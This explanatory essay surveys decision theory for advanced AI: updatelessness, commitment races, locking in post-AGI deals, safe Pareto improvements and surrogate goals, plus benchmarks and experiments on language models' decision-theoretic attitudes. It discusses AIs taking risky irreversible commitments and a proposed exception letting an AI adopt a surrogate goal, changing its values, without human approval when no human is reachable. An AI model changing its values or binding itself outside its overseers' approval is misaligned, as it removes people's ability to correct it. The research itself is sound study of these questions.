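If she cares about the average per copy, it is worth −$0.10. According to UDT, two people who disagree about whether to buy have different preferences, and neither has miscalculated a probability. Dai asks whether that is correct and where such preferences are supposed to come from. The deliberators would need to answer both questions, because an AI that can copy itself will make choices like this one.

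Kosoy is more optimistic. She thinks that the list reduces to two problems in her own research, and that work since Dai drew it up has reinforced the intuition behind UDT, even though none of the old attempts to formalize it is correct. One of her two problems shows how hard the judgement might be. Her theory of agents as part of the physical world implies a principle that doesn't fit human values well. She considers several ways out, such as changing the theory, admitting that people aren't agents of that kind, or accepting that experiences worse than death don't matter or don't exist. She dislikes the last option and is sceptical of it, but hasn't ruled it out. Deliberators might wrongly adopt it if they trusted the mathematics too much, or reject an otherwise correct theory because it conflicted with their intuitions.

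Her other problem concerns bargaining. Agents begin by demanding the best payoff they could get and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can secure what it wants. She first claimed that such agents would reach outcomes that no one could improve on without making someone else worse off. When Dai asked about the details, she realized that some of her thinking had been confused and withdrew part of the claim. With more than two players, the agents can fail to reach such outcomes even if they are identical and the game is symmetric. The mistake came to light within a single conversation, which is encouraging for a process built on people consulting one another. The exchange also suggests that a tree of Hughs would need members who think differently enough to ask such questions.

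Dai remained unconvinced that her approach would succeed. In his experience, an approach to a philosophical question can look close to a final solution until new problems show that it is still far away. He said he tended to be sceptical of new ideas, and admitted that this had served him badly when the inventor of Bitcoin wrote to him. Soto reported that he and Demski had run into some of the same problems while trying to formalize updatelessness about logic. Another reader had thought little of Dai's essay when it came out, but agreed with its main point after working on specific problems about trade between agents that can't communicate.

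Dai's move to metaphilosophy makes sense against this background. Under HCH, an AI follows whatever Hugh would find convincing after consulting his copies. HCH doesn't explain why what convinces him should be true, or how he could recognize a wrong turn after a hundred years of argument. A good theory of how people answer philosophical questions might explain both, and would also help designers decide how long the deliberators should go on and which of their verdicts to trust. Without one, designers would have to rely on Hugh's judgement about priors with little evidence that anyone judges them well.

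## What to give an AI while the question is open

Developers may well build very capable AIs before anyone can say whose judgement about priors to trust. Those AIs will still respond in some way when Omega asks for $100 or a rival refuses to swerve, because training instils habits of reasoning whether or not developers chose them. Developers therefore have to ask which starting disposition would do the least lasting damage if it turned out to be wrong.

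| Starting disposition | What may become irreversible | What the AI may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed degree of updatelessness | The prior, and the choice of which facts to set aside | Anything its designers failed to imagine |
| Updateful, but able to change itself | The first rule it binds itself to | Gains from predictors that made their forecasts before it changed |
| No binding commitments until it has reflected | Rivals' commitments, made while it waits | Deals that others will make only early |
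| Free to work out the answer | Whatever its starting rule leads it to adopt | Better answers that its starting rule can't recognize |

Designers could soften the first option by making the agent open-minded, but it might not stay open-minded. *Open-minded updatelessness* lists three reasons it could have for changing: being open may take more computation, the agent may fear acquiring beliefs or values it now rejects, and others may respond differently to a policy that is easy to simulate. In the game of Chicken, for instance, "always dare" is easier for a rival to predict than a policy that depends on what the agent may later think of.

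Under the second option, an updateful agent that foresees Omega's game will commit, before the toss, to paying. This fixes the prior it will use, at a moment its designers didn't choose, so the option leaves less open than it seems to. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, therefore treats a resolution to follow UDT as a commitment in itself. Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that commitment races will push early AIs into making this commitment hastily.

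A rule against binding commitments would prevent this, and how much the AI loses by following it depends on how many chances it will get. Suppose it will play Chicken 100 times against rivals who foresee its policy. If it commits at once to holding firm, it gets 300 in total if all the rivals are normal predictors, but −150 if half of them always dare. If it instead yields for ten games while it studies its rivals, then adopts the better policy, it gets 280 in the first case and 100 in the second. Waiting is better if the second case is more than about 7% likely. If there will be only one game, the AI gets 1 by waiting and either 3 or −1.5 by committing, so the threshold rises to 44%. The rule is hardest to defend when one early encounter decides everything, and the pressure to commit is also greatest then.

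### Deals that are possible only early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the general case against always waiting. Some deals, such as insuring a house against lightning, are possible only before either side knows how things will turn out.

In the paper's main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of using advanced AI to gain control of almost all future resources. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so their utility is the logarithm of their resources. Each side therefore values the gamble as much as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, while an agreement to share equally would give each 5,000. But if one side's chance of winning rises to 95%, that side values the gamble at 10,000^0.95, or about 6,310 units, and will no longer agree to an equal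 split. Forethought calculates that both sides would accept an equal split only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

This resembles counterfactual mugging because both sides want the agreement beforehand, but the winner would gain by breaking it afterwards. Forethought discusses several ways to enforce it, such as growing in step so that neither side gets a decisive lead, or jointly building an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms. An updateless AI whose prior gave each side even odds of winning could keep the agreement without an enforcer, provided the other side could foresee that it would. An AI that isn't allowed to bind itself couldn't offer this assurance.

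The main argument against early deals is that people would make huge decisions before they were wise enough. Forethought compares this to letting children sign long-term employment contracts. It also notes that when Russians received vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most sold them almost immediately for trivial sums.

Safeguards could reduce the danger. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which arguably made signing it possible. But the new terms will favor a side that is much stronger when a deal comes up for renewal, and both sides may race to improve their positions beforehand. The parties could instead let an agreed future AI cancel the deal if it finds that the original reasoning was bad, given what they could have known. The AI would have to distinguish bad reasoning from a party's regret at losing. Open-minded updatelessness relies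 on a similar distinction.

Another safeguard is a cap on how much people can stake, which Forethought suggests might be, say, 10% of their future resources. A cap would preserve much of the benefit for the two powers. If the winner owed the loser only a tenth of its 10,000 units, the winner would end up with 9,000 and the loser with 1,001. Beforehand, the arrangement would be worth about 3,000 guaranteed units to each, thirty times the value of having no deal. The figure depends heavily on logarithmic utility, though, and an agent that valued every unit equally would gain nothing by sharing.

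### Safe Pareto improvements

Some early commitments may be useful even to agents that disagree about what is fair. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) treats SPIs as transformations of the agents' whole set of strategies.

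Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 100 units to divide. A demands 50 and B demands 80, so they go to war, which destroys 80 units and leaves A with 8 and B with 12. They could have agreed beforehand to simulate the war if their demands clashed, and to divide all 100 units in the same proportion as the simulated outcome. A would then get 40 and B would get 60. If their demands were compatible, the agreement would change nothing. Neither AI has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which had rival bargaining solutions, couldn't do either.

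However, making conflict less destructive may encourage bigger demands. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to demand 20 or 50. If B demands 50, it is sure to get 50. Without the agreement to simulate wars, demanding 80 is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 12 = 46, so B demands 50. With the agreement, demanding 80 is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70, so B demands 80. If A was going to demand 50, it now gets 40 instead of the 50 it would have got without the agreement.

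The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that A might therefore impose. Under *participation independence*, B must make the same demand whether or not A joins the agreement, so A can't provoke a higher demand by joining. But B might still demand 80 from everyone because it expects most agents to join. *Foreknowledge independence* rules this out. It requires B to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that A wouldn't join, which is 50. This also protects agents outside the agreement, who would otherwise face B's higher demand and a real war. Researchers haven't settled which condition an AI would have to satisfy for others to cooperate with it.

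A *surrogate goal* is another kind of SPI. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. An AI builds a successor that cares slightly more about some new, otherwise unimportant thing than about what the AI values. A blackmailer then does better to threaten the new thing, and if he carries out the threat, he destroys nothing that the AI originally cared about. The successor has to give in to these threats about as readily as it would have to the old ones, because if it gave in less often, the blackmailer would go back to threatening what the AI originally cared about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) is about building such goals into agents that run on language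 models.

### Closing off good options by waiting

The Center expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without anyone's help. Its 2026 research agenda is about the chance that AIs or their developers rule out SPIs before that happens. For example, developers worried about misalignment might strictly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to reach a human.

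Waiting may also rule them out. A surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has the goal when it sets its demands would lose something if a rival carried out a threat, so it has a reason to keep those demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, knowing that any threat will later target something it doesn't yet care about, it has much less reason to hold back. More generally, it might be harder to get a rival to accept an SPI once one side has moved, so an AI that waits could lose the chance if its rival moves first.

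The Center doesn't claim to know how likely this is. It plans to study when agents have an incentive to accept an SPI, and to collect scenarios where early choices would prevent one. It acknowledges that training AIs to avoid bad commitments might delay useful ones too much. So a rule against committing early would need exceptions, and whoever wrote them would already have to understand bargaining fairly well.

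### Whether the AI can work it out

One argument for leaving these questions to a superintelligence is that people understand them poorly and it will presumably reason about decision theory better than anyone alive. Any prior or bargaining rule that people choose now probably contains mistakes that a superintelligence wouldn't make. It could also quickly do the work that has occupied human researchers since 2009. On this view, developers should concentrate on building an AI that wants what they want and let it handle the rest.

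Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center's agenda, agrees that people can leave some of the work to AIs, but less than this argument suggests. Commitment races seem unusually subtle to him, and an AI could be very good at ordinary planning, or at getting a group to cooperate, without handling them well. Early systems may face a commitment race before they have thought about the subject, and he sees no reason to assume that they will do better than people who have specialized in it. Their developers may also make a mistake before then, for example by training an AI to insist on one "fair" policy without precautions for meeting an agent with a different idea of fairness.

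He also doubts that all capable AIs will converge on a single right decision theory, especially in time for the most important choices. An AI could share its developers' values and still take risks they would reject, because those risks are reasonable under its decision theory. The Center adds that decision-theoretic attitudes may not correct themselves, so later AIs' attitudes could depend on what earlier AIs or people happened to think.

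DiGiovanni's reply shows that the AI making the first binding choice may not be a mature superintelligence. That is enough to make the fourth option risky on its own, even if a mature superintelligence would reason well. Evidence about current models gives this concern some support. Anthropic notes that models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can check the answer by experiment or proof, because training relies on reliable feedback. The Center's impression is that current models reason poorly about SPIs even when it gives them a lot of background, though this is anecdotal and could soon be out of date.

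At a minimum, DiGiovanni would tell AIs to be cautious about hard decision theory problems that they may have to face without consulting anyone. This combines the third and fourth options, because the AI may think about the answer but should be slow to bind itself to one. The people the AI does consult would also need to know something about the subject.

### What tests of language models have measured

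Oesterheld and his co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. The current version, DTBench, comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model can work out what a given decision theory recommends, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 have no objectively correct answers and cover the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

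More capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory over causal decision theory on the attitude questions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this again when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. But this preference is little evidence about whether a model is updateless, because a standard evidential decision theorist still refuses to pay Omega.

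Emery Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer and set aside those that also measured something else, leaving 17. On 13 of them, she thinks updateful evidential decision theory, updateless evidential decision theory and functional decision theory all recommend the same answer. The two evidential versions recommend different answers on only two. One of the questions she set aside asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a new agent will learn to behave more as causal decision theory recommends. Opus answered no every time, which counts as the "causal" answer but may only reflect its view of an assistant's duties.

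No published test seems to report models' answers to counterfactual mugging separately. The closest evidence is which decision theory they name when asked which is correct. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. An agent that followed this theory would pay Omega. But a model can name a theory without saying which prior to use or giving anything up.

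The experiment's main result shows how easily training can change such answers. The researchers had the model Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got nothing. A copy that defected against a cooperator got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each by how well its choice did on average against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 12 attempts cooperate, for instance, a cooperator scores

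(11 × 1 − 4 × 1)/15 ≈ 0.47,

while a defector scores (12 × 2)/15 = 1.6. Defectors always come out ahead within a group, so training favours defection, although a group in which everyone cooperates does better than one in which everyone defects.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench, 24 of its answers to attitude questions switched from evidential to causal, and 2 switched the other way. The researchers stress that they made the effect as easy as possible to produce, that real training is very unlikely to copy this game directly, and that developers might be able to reverse the effect. But a developer that trained agents to compete with one another could change their decision theory without intending to.

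The wording of a question also matters, so a model's answer to one question may be a poor guide to what it will say when the same choice comes up in another form. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating with a copy of itself was irrational, and afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 attempts. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it still answered no all 20 times. In its reasoning, it came to agree with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal poll, found the major models unanimous on Newcomb's problem, but its author calls it only an exploration.

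Tests of what models do give less consistent results. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, with ten trials at each setting. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and in none at 100%.

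The researchers also told five of the models what the similarity score was based on. In some trials, it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence of how another player will decide. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognized this, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. This weakens the hope that AIs will avoid commitment races by noticing that they reason alike. An AI that accepts any number labelled "similarity" would be easy to mislead about how closely a rival's choices match its own.

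A test of whether a model is updateless would have to give the model something to lose. An experimenter could give it a budget that it needs for a later task, toss a coin with a known probability of heads, and ask for part of the budget if the coin lands tails. With the usual stakes, an updateless agent would pay if the probability of heads was 50% and refuse if it was 0.5%, even though it knows in both cases that the coin landed tails. An agent that paid in both cases might just be compliant. Repeating the test with a digit of pi instead of a coin would show whether the agent treats mathematical facts differently.

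The Center is planning tests for a more immediate danger, that a model will endorse an irreversible commitment without looking for safer alternatives. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to begin and what should count as a clear failure. The Center plans to test models first in conversations, then in negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and it isn't sure how much it can learn about later models from the behaviour of current ones.
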